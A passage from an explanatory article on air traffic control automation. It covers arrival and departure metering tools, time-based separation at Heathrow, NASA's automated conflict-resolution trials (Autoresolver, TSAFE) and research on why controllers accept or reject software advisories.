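The controller also has to carry out the new order. In the group of four, the second medium aircraft has to overtake both heavy ones. The controller may need to turn the heavy aircraft onto longer paths, keep the medium one clear of them and their wakes, and watch all three until the new sequence is established. This adds radio calls and chances for error when the controller is already busy. If the computer revises the order halfway through, the controller has to undo some of that work.

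Airlines also have reasons to object. The first heavy aircraft would have landed immediately but now waits more than two and a half minutes, burning more fuel than a smaller aircraft would. It may also carry more passengers with connections to catch. If the medium aircraft belong to a competitor, the heavy aircraft's owner bears the cost of a delay that benefits another airline. First come, first served wastes some runway time, but everyone can see that it is fair.

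A compromise is to let each aircraft move at most one place from its original position. In a long alternating stream, this is enough to form pairs of heavies and pairs of mediums and achieve the full 6% gain. Controllers would have to arrange one overtaking manoeuvre for every four landings.

### Why facilities ignored metering or switched it off

Metering had trouble gaining acceptance even without reordering. The FAA had spent more than 15 years and $675 million on tools that space aircraft by time when the DOT Office of Inspector General published *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015). Its auditors visited seven en-route centres and seven TRACONs that had TBFM. Some facilities used it, others opted out, and three had assigned nobody to manage it.

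At six of the seven en-route centres, controllers said TBFM increased their workload. One reason was the delay countdown, which could fluctuate erratically. A controller who slowed an aircraft to meet one time might have to call the pilot again when the time changed. Most facilities also used metering only in peak periods, so a controller feeding several airports might have to space one stream by time while spacing another by miles.

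Bad weather caused a different problem, because pilots fly around storms and the software cannot accurately predict a landing time without the flight's route. Facilities either switched metering off in such weather or ignored its times, so the tool was least useful on days when delays were likely to be worst. The FAA had planned an enhancement to keep metering going while flights were on diverted routes, but by 2015 it had postponed this indefinitely.

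Each facility also had to adapt the software carefully to its own routes and airspace, and the FAA did not test whether these changes worked. Oakland Center struggled to set the system up for San Francisco and could not rely on the neighbouring centres at Los Angeles, Salt Lake City and Seattle to help manage its arrivals. The FAA had no national training programme for controllers, so facilities developed their own training, mostly on the job. The FAA eventually produced a 90-minute online course.

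From January 2012 to December 2013, controllers filed at least 54 voluntary safety reports about the metering tools. In two of them, controllers said that switching from distance-based to time-based spacing during heavy traffic made their work more complex and distracting and led to a loss of separation.

These figures cannot show how often metering went wrong, because the auditors did not choose the facilities at random and people file voluntary safety reports mainly when there is a problem. But an internal FAA study in 2014 had found much the same faults and listed 45 improvements. Many of the causes were ordinary management failures that better training and agreements between facilities could have fixed.

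Metering also adds work for the en-route controller, who has to make an aircraft lose three minutes, while the approach controllers and the airlines get the smoother flow. Even the approach controllers did not always notice an improvement. At four of the seven TRACONs, controllers complained that aircraft on new descent routes were arriving too close together, and they blamed the centres using TBFM.

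MITRE estimated that new routes and smoother descents around Houston, which TBFM helped make possible, would save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel, near the bottom of the $5.8 million to $16.7 million it had expected. It also found that TBFM might be adding delay, but left the cost of any such delay out of the estimate.

### An unused system at Washington

The FAA had not activated the metering system at another facility, Potomac TRACON, which brings arrivals to Reagan National Airport. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the airport's traffic after the January 2025 collision near Washington. According to its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the facility had had TBFM for 10 to 12 years, and its controllers had trained on it. FAA records gave the reason for not activating it as "budget constraints and other program priorities".

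The tower asked for 4 miles between arrivals from 8.15 on the evening of the accident, so that departing aircraft could take off in the gaps. Of the 16 aircraft that arrived between then and the collision, nine were less than 4 miles from another at the runway. An FAA review scheduled before the accident found that Potomac provided 4 miles for 90% of arrivals when it handed them to the tower, but only 60% still had it at the runway.

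Aircraft slow down as they approach, which shortens the distance between them. Two aircraft 5 miles apart at 180 knots are 100 seconds apart. If both slow to 140 knots and stay 100 seconds apart, the distance shrinks to 3.9 miles. The FAA review similarly concluded that Potomac would have to provide 5 miles at the handover to leave 4 at the runway. A schedule based on runway times allows for this slowing from the start.

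When gaps were too small, tower controllers often asked pilots to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. The airliner's crew agreed to switch that night. The approach to runway 33 passed over a helicopter route with a maximum height of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft on the approach. The NTSB concluded that metering would give the controllers more accurate spacing and reduce their workload. Metering might therefore have made such runway changes less common, but the helicopter route would still have been dangerous.

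Metering also could not have solved the airport's shortage of capacity. In 2023 Potomac asked for lower arrival rates, for example 28 aircraft an hour instead of 32 on runway 19 in good weather. The tower's operations manager said district management called the request "too political". Airlines also bunched their flights together. Soper (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the airport sometimes handled 80 or more take-offs and landings an hour, although its scheduling limit was 67. A metering tool can spread out a bunch of arrivals, but the delay grows if the demand continues.

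The FAA reduced the arrival rate after the accident. It began partial use of TBFM at Potomac in October 2025 and expected full use by March 2026.

### Tools for the last 50 miles

TBFM brings aircraft to the edge of the approach airspace in good order, but approach controllers still have to merge them for the runway. The FAA has tried three times to give them a tool for this. In 1999 it began to introduce NASA's passive Final Approach Spacing Tool, which had technical problems and was hard to adapt to each site. Auditors also found that controller acceptance was a major barrier, and the FAA never fully deployed the tool. The FAA then spent 11 years and $7.5 million on the Relative Position Indicator before abandoning it in 2013. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA had designed this tool for busy airports but found that it did not meet the needs of controllers there.

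New approaches at Seattle used satellite navigation to follow precise curved paths, which are shorter but hard for a controller to merge with straight ones. The FAA introduced the approaches without the Relative Position Indicator, the tool meant to help with the merging, and fewer than 1% of eligible arrivals flew them.

NASA's next attempt, Terminal Sequencing and Spacing (TSAS), extended the schedule to the merge points near the airport and added the slot markers and speed advisories. NASA tested it in 16 human-in-the-loop simulations, with more than 500 hours of evaluation. A common measure was the share of arrivals that could stay on their satellite-navigation route without a controller taking them off it:

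| What the controllers had | Arrivals that stayed on the route |
|---|---|
| Existing methods | 42% |
| A schedule for the approach airspace | 68% |
| The schedule, slot markers and speed advisories | 92% |

The markers and advisories thus added almost as much as the schedule. TSAS also reduced errors in the spacing between arrivals by 25 to 35%, and controllers used its tools readily. In simulations of busy periods at Phoenix, even controllers new to the system kept more aircraft on these routes, according to *System-Level Performance Evaluation of ATD-1 Ground-Based Technologies*. Bienert, Borade and colleagues studied how to combine the markers with two other changes the FAA was making to approach displays and rules. One was a set of cones that warn a controller when aircraft are getting too close. A controller who sees an aircraft behind its slot but already near its warning cone needs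 to know at once whether to follow the marker or the cone.

These results are much better than any the auditors found for TBFM in service, but TSAS depends on TBFM. The FAA calculated that TSAS would produce the expected savings only if en-route controllers delivered aircraft within 30 seconds of their scheduled times, half the existing tolerance. Researchers can make aircraft arrive on time in a simulation, but a real airport relies on the centres where controllers distrusted the countdown.

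NASA handed TSAS to the FAA in 2014 for deployment from 2018. The FAA later postponed the start to 2019. NASA (2019) then expected the first site, Denver, to start in 2020 and forecast national fuel savings of $500 million. In March 2023, FAA officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they had deferred TSAS and had not set a new date (*Air Traffic Control Modernization*, 2023). American controllers had therefore still not received the tool with the strongest simulation results in this family.

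### European arrival managers and time-based spacing

European controllers use similar software called an arrival manager. Early versions began to order traffic around 100 miles from the airport. By then the aircraft were starting to descend, and controllers often had to put them in holding patterns. An extended arrival manager starts farther out, sometimes in another country, and sends en-route controllers requests to slow flights that are still cruising. The Maastricht centre handles such requests, but its controllers get none of the benefit, so the arrangement needs agreements between providers as well as software.

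Starting early has a disadvantage because some flights due to land in the next hour have not yet taken off. If one leaves its gate ten minutes late, the computer has to close a gap in the sequence or give the flight a different slot. An arrival manager that plans far ahead therefore works better if airports share accurate departure times. Departure managers help produce these times by planning the take-off order and working back to when each aircraft should leave its gate.

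After the arrival manager sets the sequence, another tool can refine the final gaps. NATS introduced one at Heathrow in 2015 to deal with headwinds. Suppose two aircraft need to be 4 miles apart and fly their approach at 140 knots. In still air they land 103 seconds apart, a rate of 35 an hour. In a 30-knot headwind they cover the ground at 110 knots, so they land 131 seconds apart and the rate falls to 27 or 28. But a strong headwind also disperses the wake more quickly, so the rules can hold the time between aircraft at 103 seconds instead of holding the distance at 4 miles. The aircraft can then fly 3.1 miles apart, and the rate returns to 35 an hour.

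NATS and the technology company Leidos developed the tool, now called Intelligent Approach, from research in the SESAR programme. It calculates the right time gap between each pair of aircraft and converts this into a marker on the approach controller's radar screen. The controller then tries to bring the following aircraft as close to the marker as possible.

NATS's *The History of Time Based Separation (TBS)* (2025) reports that delay from headwinds at Heathrow fell by 62% in the first year of time-based separation. On days with strong winds, the airport landed an average of 2.9 more aircraft an hour, with no increase in reported wake encounters or in go-arounds, where a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. In 2018 NATS added newer wake categories and an allowance for the time each aircraft spends on the runway.

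In December 2024 it introduced another refinement, Pairwise. The older rules put aircraft into six categories, so two types in the same category got the same gap even if one left a weaker wake. Pairwise uses the characteristics of each aircraft type. NATS (2025) compared the first five months of 2025 with the same months of 2024:

| Measure at Heathrow | January–May 2024 | January–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
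| Landings an hour, 6 to 10 a.m. | 39.32 | 40.57 |
| Arrivals with no delay | 17.84% | 24.04% |
| Average delay per arrival | 5.55 minutes | 4.46 minutes |

Landing 3% more aircraft could plausibly cut delay by 20%, because small changes in landing rate have a large effect on delay when a runway is nearly full. In the earlier example, where aircraft arrive every 60 seconds but need a gap of 77 seconds, shortening that gap by two and a half seconds reduces every aircraft's delay by about 15%. But NATS sells the tool and made the comparison itself, without another airport as a control, and it acknowledges that many other things affect performance. A less windy spring would also have reduced delay.

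The Dutch provider, LVNL, introduced Intelligent Approach at Amsterdam Schiphol at the end of January 2023, together with new wake categories. NATS's *The smoothest transition of my career* (2023) describes the results as almost immediate. Toronto was already using the tool, and Gatwick has since adopted it.

Its reception has been very different from TBFM's. One likely reason is that the marker relates to an aircraft a few miles away, in wind the system can measure, so errors have less time to build up than in a prediction made 200 miles out. The tool also barely changes how controllers work. Approach controllers already lined aircraft up a set distance apart, and the marker shows them what that distance should be.

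### Holding departures at the gate in Charlotte

The same scheduling method can reduce queues before take-off. At many airports, aircraft leave the gate when they are ready and join a line for the runway with their engines running. Airspace Technology Demonstration 2 (ATD-2), a NASA project with the FAA, airlines and the controllers' union, replaced part of that line with a virtual queue. The software predicts how long each aircraft will take to reach the runway, gives it a take-off time, and calculates when it should leave the gate. If the runway can take an aircraft in 15 minutes and taxiing takes nine, the aircraft waits six minutes at the gate, which saves fuel without delaying take-off.

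ATD-2 also helped flights join busy routes overhead. When a departure has to fit into a gap in passing traffic, the tower and the en-route centre have to agree a release time. The software looked for a gap the aircraft could reach, which reduced delay and fuel use.

NASA began testing the system at Charlotte Douglas International Airport in North Carolina in September 2017. In the first phase, it held 14.2% of departures in two of the airport's daily peaks, for an average of six minutes each, and saved about 279,000 kilograms of fuel, according to NASA. By September 2021, it had saved more than a million gallons of fuel and spared passengers 933 hours of flight delay, according to *What is the Airspace Technology Demonstration 2?* Charlotte had about 255,000 departures in 2018, so 933 hours over four years is only a few seconds per flight, and most of the benefit was in fuel.

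Holding aircraft at the gate could make flights late or block gates that arrivals need. NASA (2019) found that from 2017 to 2018, the share of flights from Charlotte that reached their destinations on time fell from 58.8% to 57.5%, while the share of flights into Charlotte that arrived on time rose from 62.1% to 64.4%. These changes are small, and weather or airline schedules could account for either.

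Fukui and Miyoshi (2024), in *Estimating tactical surface metering management's effect on aircraft fuel savings at airport*, objected that NASA's method had no comparison group. NASA added up the minutes aircraft spent at the gate instead of on the taxiway, but did not estimate how taxi times would have changed without the tool. Fukui and Miyoshi compared flights at Charlotte with similar flights elsewhere, before and after metering began, using data from November 2015 to November 2019. They estimated a saving of 39 kilograms of fuel per flight, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 64. The official figures they examined implied a saving of 3.3 kilograms per flight.

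An independent estimate 12 times higher than the developer's own is unusual and hard to explain by gate holds alone. If the tool held 14.2% of departures for six minutes each, the average hold over all departures was less than a minute. A typical single-aisle jet burns perhaps 12 kilograms a minute while taxiing on both engines, so the holds would save around 10 kilograms per flight. The other flight-scheduling functions may have added to the savings, but Charlotte may also have improved for reasons that the comparison did not control for. It seems safer to conclude that the tool saved fuel than to rely on the larger estimate. Fukui and Miyoshi also found that the savings in taxi time before take-off shrank as the trial went on, which is a poor sign for a permanent system.

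The FAA is putting these functions into a national system, the Terminal Flight Data Manager, which also replaces paper strips in control towers with electronic ones. GAO reports that the first site opened in October 2022, two years late, and that the FAA cut the number of airports from 89 to 49. Only 27 of those will get the tools for managing ground traffic. The cost has risen from $795 million to $950 million, and the FAA expects to finish in February 2030, according to AIN (2024). The plan still includes the largest airports, which the FAA estimates will provide more than 90% of the original benefits.

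### Where machine learning comes in

None of this scheduling needs machine learning. A rule such as first come, first served can set the order, and the required gaps between aircraft set the times. Learned models are useful for predicting the schedule's inputs, especially landing time, taxi time and runway occupancy (how long an aircraft takes to land and leave the runway).

Runway occupancy time matters more as tools such as Pairwise shorten the wake gaps, because an aircraft normally cannot land until the one ahead has left the runway. This time depends on the aircraft type, the exit the pilot takes, the airline's habits and whether the surface is wet. An engineer would struggle to write a rule for every combination, but a model can learn from an airport's records of many thousands of landings.

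A controller needs a safety margin on top of the average predicted time on the runway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain aircraft type takes 50 seconds on average to clear the runway and that the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the tool allows exactly 50 seconds, about half the aircraft will still be on the runway when the time is up. Allowing two standard deviations more, or 60 seconds, reduces this to about 2%. A better model with a standard deviation of 3 seconds could achieve the same 2% with 56 seconds. The smaller margin would save four seconds per landing, even though the average predicted time would be the same.

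Predictions of taxi times matter in a similar way. If they are poor, a departure tool has to keep several aircraft waiting at the runway, burning fuel, in case the next one is late. Better predictions let more of them wait at the gate. For landing times, a model can learn from past radar tracks how approach controllers usually shorten or extend the route in particular traffic, which the flight plan doesn't show. A more accurate landing time would make the en-route controller's countdown steadier, but the model would still be less accurate when storms sent aircraft along paths that were rare in its training data.

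## NASA's trials of automated conflict resolution

Heinz Erzberger of NASA's Ames Research Center writes in *Transforming the NAS* (2004) that the difficulty of getting controllers to accept arrival tools was an important motive for the research that led to the Advanced Airspace Concept. Under this concept, controllers would not have to deliver the computer's advice. The concept reused much of the software behind the Traffic Management Advisor.

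The main argument for the concept was capacity. Erzberger estimated that a controller can safely monitor about 15 aircraft in a sector. He thought providers in the busiest regions could no longer get round this limit by splitting sectors. He expected decision aids to bring small gains, far short of doubling capacity. In his concept, ground software would find and resolve conflicts and send clearances by datalink without a controller's approval. One sector could then replace three to five existing ones, and the airspace could hold two to three times as much traffic.

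Pilots could also ask the ground computer for a new route or level. If two crews wanted to fly through the same gap between storms, the computer would change their routes just enough to keep them apart. Controllers would manage traffic flows, handle aircraft without datalink and take over any aircraft whose datalink failed. They could still change a flight's route, but the computer would have to check the change first. A conflict probe makes wrong predictions when controllers don't enter their clearances, and in this system the same omission could lead the computer to send an aircraft into another's path.

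### How the Autoresolver chooses a clearance

NASA called the main conflict-solving software the Autoresolver. It takes a list of conflicts from a conflict probe and starts with the pair of aircraft that would lose separation first. It normally waits until the loss is eight minutes away, because many predictions made earlier turn out to be false. *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* (Erzberger, 2006) describes an early version, which used rules based partly on controllers' methods.

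The software first classifies the conflict. Erzberger lists 12 main types, eight of which involve an arriving aircraft. The type determines which aircraft the software will try to move first, and how. If one aircraft is climbing and the other cruising, the software first tries to level off the climbing one temporarily. In SKYbrary's example, where the crossing traffic was at 36,000 feet, the software would try 35,000 feet first and then lower levels. The climb would resume about a minute after the aircraft were safely apart.

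Next come the candidate manoeuvres, in order of preference. For two cruising aircraft on crossing routes there are up to 86:

| Manoeuvre | Options for each aircraft | Options for both |
|---|---|---|
| Climb by up to 2,000 feet or descend by up to 3,000 | 5 | 10 |
| Turn off the route and rejoin it later | Up to 32 | Up to 64 |
| Speed up or slow down | 6 | 12 |

The software tries altitude changes for both aircraft before any turns, because fast-time simulations showed that this order caused less delay. For two arrivals heading for the same point, it tries speed changes first.

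Most of the turns come from a formula for losing a set amount of time. An aircraft that leaves its route and rejoins it flies two sides of a triangle instead of one. Let R be the direct distance to the point where it rejoins, δ the extra distance it has to fly, and ψ the angle of the first turn. By the law of cosines, the length of the first leg is

L = δ(R + δ/2) / (R(1 − cos ψ) + δ)

Suppose an aircraft flying at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, has to reach a point 100 miles ahead one minute late, so it must fly 8 extra miles. It can turn 30 degrees and fly 39 miles before turning back toward the point, or turn 45 degrees and fly 22 miles before turning back. All the turning points that give this delay lie on an ellipse. When traffic blocks one path, the software can try another with the same arrival time.

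A second program then checks whether the aircraft can fly each candidate path, using a detailed model of its performance and the wind. A conflict probe compares the path with the paths of all other aircraft, usually adding a 2-mile buffer to the 5-mile minimum. The new path must solve the original conflict without causing another, typically for the next 12 minutes. For most conflicts between cruising aircraft, the software needed fewer than five attempts. If every candidate fails, the software tries again as the conflict gets closer.

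The 2006 version accepted the first candidate that passed. Controllers and pilots in later trials wanted a choice of turns, levels and speeds, so NASA changed the software to keep searching. *Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM*, by Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu, describes a version that picks the solution with the least delay. This is often a short cut. If a flight plan has a bend in it, sending the aircraft straight to a later point may avoid the conflict and save time.

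A controller may not want the solution with the least delay if, for example, it leaves an aircraft that somebody has to keep watching. In *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues asked controllers when a mathematically optimal solution would be a poor one for the people involved.

### TSAFE, the independent safety layer

A separate program, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE), would take over if the Autoresolver failed or found no solution in time. Erzberger expected the main software to need more than a million lines of code, too many for engineers to prove it reliable enough to work unsupervised. TSAFE would do much less and need only about 20,000 lines, which engineers could check rigorously. It would run on its own computers and share no software with the main system, so that a single bug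 could not disable both.

TSAFE checks for conflicts about three minutes ahead. It predicts two paths for each aircraft, one that continues its present course and one that follows its flight plan, and compares all four combinations for each pair of aircraft. The existing short-term conflict alert uses only the first kind of path and a conflict probe uses the second, so both can miss a conflict in which one aircraft follows its plan and the other does not. TSAFE also warns of situations where a single mistake would be dangerous, such as an aircraft descending to a level just 1,000 feet above another.

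In replays of real losses of separation, TSAFE would have warned earlier than the existing alert and missed fewer cases. Checking more paths produces more false alerts, although Erzberger did not find this a serious problem with a three-minute look-ahead.

TSAFE's solutions are deliberately simple turns to a heading or changes of level. Each should keep the aircraft clear of conflicts for about four minutes, but includes no route back. The Autoresolver can use that time to search for a complete solution. Erzberger and colleagues also wanted TSAFE to have its own datalink, and *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* proposes Mode S, which works through the aircraft's transponder. Both programs would still depend on surveillance data, so a wrong aircraft position could cause errors in both.

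### Manual, interactive and automatic control

The first human-in-the-loop trial of the resolution algorithm took place at Ames in 2007. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) reports that the nine participants were four retired controllers, four pilots who had recently graduated in aviation, and a student preparing to enter controller training. The conference paper on the trial, *Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance for NextGen* (Prevot, Homola and Mercer, 2008), refers simply to "controllers".

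Each participant worked alone on an area combining two real sectors, with about 30 aircraft at normal traffic, 60 at double, and 90 at triple. Conflicts increase faster than traffic because any two aircraft can conflict, and going from 30 aircraft to 90 raises the number of pairs from 435 to 4,005. The half-hour scenarios therefore had about eight conflicts at normal traffic, 32 at double, and 61 or 73 at triple.

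In manual mode, the participants had a list of conflicts and could test their own solutions before sending them, much as controllers can with iFACTS. In interactive mode, they could also ask the algorithm for a solution, which they could accept, change or reject. In automatic mode, the algorithm resolved the conflicts and nobody intervened. The average number of losses of separation in each half-hour run was:

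| Traffic | Manual | Interactive | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Triple | 28.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

At triple traffic, participants in manual mode had nearly one loss of separation a minute. They abandoned four of these runs, and one retired controller gave up both times. The algorithm's advice cut losses of separation to about a seventh of that number. The same people worked the same traffic in both modes, and the difference was statistically significant at double and triple traffic, so this is good evidence that the advice helped.

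The difference between 4.1 and 3.5 losses is weak evidence about whether keeping a person involved is safer than leaving conflicts to the algorithm. Homola ran each automatic scenario only once and left these runs out of the statistical tests. The participants could also act on conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead, while the algorithm acted only from eight minutes ahead.

Delay showed a similar pattern. At triple traffic, each clearance added an average of 81 seconds in manual mode, 37 in interactive and 45 in automatic, although the difference between manual and interactive was not statistically significant. The algorithm might have done better with other settings, because in this trial it tried turns before changes of level, the order that Erzberger had found less efficient, and it could not change an aircraft's speed.

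Even 3.5 losses of separation in half an hour would be far too many in real operations. But the trial did not include TSAFE, and the algorithm stopped offering solutions two minutes before a loss, so the full system might have prevented some of them.

Participants rated their workload every five minutes on a scale from 1 to 7. At triple traffic, the average rating was 5.1 in manual mode and 2.9 in interactive mode. At normal traffic it was about 1 in both, which suggests that the trial left out much of a controller's job. Participants did not have to accept handovers, talk to pilots or look for conflicts. In an earlier Ames trial with similar traffic and most of the usual tasks, the average was nearly 4.

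### Accepting advice under time pressure

Homola also recorded how often participants used the algorithm's solutions in interactive mode, and asked how acceptable they found them:

| Traffic | Resolutions using the algorithm | Its solutions that participants changed or rejected | Acceptability, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73% | 9.2% | 6.6 |
| Double | 86% | 6.6% | 6.3 |
| Triple | 96% | 2.9% | 5.7 |

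As traffic increased, people overrode the software less but also found its solutions less acceptable. Homola suggests that people may have accepted the solutions out of necessity. At triple traffic, they attempted an average of 109 resolutions in half an hour, or one about every 16 seconds, which is hardly enough time to look for a better solution or even check the one on the screen.

A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that controllers agree with an aid, because they may have stopped checking it. Controllers in this trial had also been told that the conflict detection was perfect, so they had less reason to check than they would when handling real traffic.

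### Weather, radio calls and missing datalinks

Several of the simplifications made the algorithm's task easier. Every aircraft had datalink, and the simulated aircraft accepted nearly all clearances automatically. Erzberger allowed up to two minutes for the whole exchange with real crews. Giving the clearances by voice would have been impractical at triple traffic. At ten seconds each, including the pilot's reply, 109 clearances would fill 18 of the 30 minutes.

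A later simulation by Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues, reported in *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, mixed aircraft with and without datalink. The number without datalink rose from about five to 20 during each run. Erzberger thought a controller could monitor 15 aircraft, so the unequipped aircraft alone eventually exceeded that number. A controller might manage a few unequipped aircraft, but could not handle most of a busy sector's traffic by voice quickly enough.

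Other trials gave controllers more of their normal work. In *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010), the software detected and resolved conflicts but deferred some cases to the controller. A comparison of arrangements ranging from near-present-day control to almost full automation found that the most automated one performed best. Controllers rated it highly at twice the existing peak capacity, but some aircraft still lost separation.

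Prevot, Homola and colleagues (2011) added storms and arrival times in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*. Fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors took part over four afternoons in early 2010, a more convincing group than the nine participants in 2007. The Ames team concluded that, with further refinements, automated separation could routinely handle en-route traffic levels that are unachievable today.

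Four afternoons of testing can show whether controllers find a system workable, but not whether it is safe enough for routine use. In the 2007 trial, automatic mode had no losses of separation at normal traffic levels, but it ran for only about an hour in total. If losses happened at random three times an hour on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that hour. To show with 95% confidence that losses occur less than once in 10,000 hours on average, researchers would need about 30,000 hours without one.

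### When the automation fails

NASA therefore also had to study failures deliberately. The 2007 trial did not include any, and Homola named recovery from failed conflict detection as a subject for further research. A later trial examined abnormal situations from both the controller's and the pilot's side. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) examined how responsibility for resolving conflicts could pass between the software and the controller.

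That handover is hard because the software allows more traffic than a person can control. The manual runs at triple traffic suggest what would happen if the Autoresolver stopped working but conflict detection continued. Participants in those runs had nearly one loss of separation a minute, even though they had been in charge from the start. A controller who had been supervising the software would first have to work out what was happening.

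The concept's main defence is that every aircraft should already have a path free of conflicts for the next several minutes, usually at least ten. If the main system stopped, traffic could continue on these paths while TSAFE checked for immediate danger. Erzberger cites a fault-tree analysis, which estimates accident risk from the ways individual parts can fail. The preliminary analysis found that the concept could be considerably safer than the existing system. But it relied partly on assumptions about future equipment and operations, and the short trials could not test the failure rates it used.

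After those first minutes, the controllers could stop more aircraft from entering, but they would still have to keep the ones already there apart until enough had left. Dwyer and Landry point out that a system run entirely from the ground would barely change the pilots' role. Controllers would therefore handle most of the takeover, and they would need enough time and information to do it safely.

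### Why the concept did not enter service

In 2004, the FAA's plans did not allow a ground computer to send clearances critical to separation without a controller's approval. Erzberger therefore proposed introducing the software gradually. At first, it would send only route changes that began at least six minutes after they were sent, so that the controller had time to cancel them. Later, it would control a single large sector at high altitude, for example above 37,000 feet, mainly for aircraft with datalink.

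Erzberger expected the initial system to increase capacity by 0 to 30%, depending on how many aircraft were equipped. Doubling or tripling capacity would require aircraft that could follow a path precisely in both position and time. The FAA would have had to accept a major change in responsibility, and airlines would have had to pay for equipment, well before they saw the largest gains.

The growth in traffic that was supposed to justify automated conflict resolution did not happen. When Homola wrote in 2008, forecasters expected traffic to triple by 2025, but American traffic in 2026 was still below its 2000 level. This was probably the biggest obstacle, since a provider short of certified controllers has little reason to take on a new kind of risk for capacity it doesn't need. An automated system might still have helped with the staff shortage, but NASA had designed and tested it mainly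 for much heavier traffic.

NASA also worked on less radical uses of the same technology. In *A Near-Term Concept for Trajectory-Based Operations with Air/Ground Data Link Communication*, McNally, Mueller and colleagues proposed combining datalink with path-planning tools in the near term. In *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, Tang studied a prototype that warns controllers of conflicts near airports but leaves them to resolve the conflicts.

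Ames was still researching how to divide separation work between people and software in 2014, according to an overview of its work by Prevot and colleagues (2014). The resolution algorithm appeared again in SAE International's technology brief *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control (AAC) Versions 1 and 2* (2019). NASA does not appear to have published any new controller trials of the Autoresolver since 2025. Homola is still publishing on airspace, and his NASA profile lists a 2026 paper, *Coordinating the Sky Above*.

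## Advice that resembles the controller's own: MUFASA, MAHALO and JARVIS

In Homola's trial, participants changed or rejected 9% of the Autoresolver's solutions at normal traffic levels, although the software had checked each one for conflicts. European researchers have studied why controllers turn down sound advice, and whether they would accept more of it if it resembled their own solutions.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, attributes the failure of several earlier conflict-resolution tools to poor acceptance. Designers usually built such tools to minimise something measurable, such as distance flown or fuel burnt, but controllers tend to want a solution that takes little effort and still works if something goes slightly wrong.

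### Several good answers to one conflict

Suppose A is flying east and B is flying north at the same level, both at 480 knots. Each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross, so they will reach it together in five minutes. If the controller turns either aircraft by an angle θ, to the left or the right, the closest distance between them becomes

d = √2 × D × sin(θ/2)

where D is the distance to the crossing point. (This ignores the few seconds the turn takes.) A 15-degree turn gives 7.4 miles, and so does turning both aircraft 7.5 degrees to the right. The solutions differ in other ways, as these figures show for aircraft that turn back soon after the closest approach:

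| Solution | Time to closest approach | Total extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| A turns right and passes behind B | 4.4 minutes | About 2.5 miles |
| A turns left and passes in front of B | 5.8 minutes | About 3 miles |
| Both turn right | 5.0 minutes | About 1.5 miles |

Under international right-of-way rules, A should give way because B is on its right. But according to Westin, controllers often disregard this and turn whichever aircraft they prefer behind the other, because they then hardly need to watch the pair. Others prefer to turn both, which shares the delay. Software that minimised total distance would also turn both, but this would require a second radio call. All these solutions are safe, and the best one depends on what the controller cares about.

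Strategic conformance is the degree to which a tool's way of solving problems appears to match the controller's, in both the solution and the reasoning behind it. A program might turn aircraft A behind aircraft B because this burns the least fuel, while the controller would do so to avoid having to watch the pair. They agree in this case, but might not if the wind changed. Conversely, two controllers may both follow the rule "turn one behind the other" but choose different aircraft to turn. A controller normally sees only the tool's solution and has to guess the reasoning.

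### MUFASA's disguised replays

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested the idea in a SESAR project called MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation). They had no algorithm that could reliably solve conflicts the way a particular controller would, so they used recordings of the controllers themselves.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. They had 2.5 years' experience on average, and three were still in training. In the first week, they worked by hand through short simulated scenarios, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft. The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points so the controllers would meet the same conflict four times without recognising it.

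In the fourth week, the same controllers worked with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solutions. The others came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and afterwards they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

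| Measure | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The comparison is fair because both kinds of advisory worked and the controllers thought both came from a machine. However, the simulation allowed no level changes and ran at four times normal speed, so it shows the effect only for quick decisions about headings and speeds.

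Busier traffic raised acceptance by almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 75% of advisories in the busy scenarios and 57% in the quiet ones. The researchers suspected that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. Homola had suspected the same of the participants at Ames.

MUFASA also varied the aid's authority. In some runs, an advisory took effect only if the controller accepted it. In others, the aid carried it out after 15 seconds unless the controller objected. The change in authority made no detectable difference, probably because controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, well before the limit.

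### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 (25%) of the 256 replays of their own solutions. TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* gives the number as 61, or nearly a quarter.

Controllers may have rejected replays of their own solutions because they had changed their minds. Suppose they always accept an advisory that matches what they would choose now, and accept other workable solutions 56.6% of the time, as they did with colleagues' solutions. If a replay matches the present choice with probability c, the acceptance rate for replays is c + 0.566(1 − c). This equals 75% when c is 0.42, so inconsistency could explain all the rejections only if controllers would choose the same solution again less than half the time.

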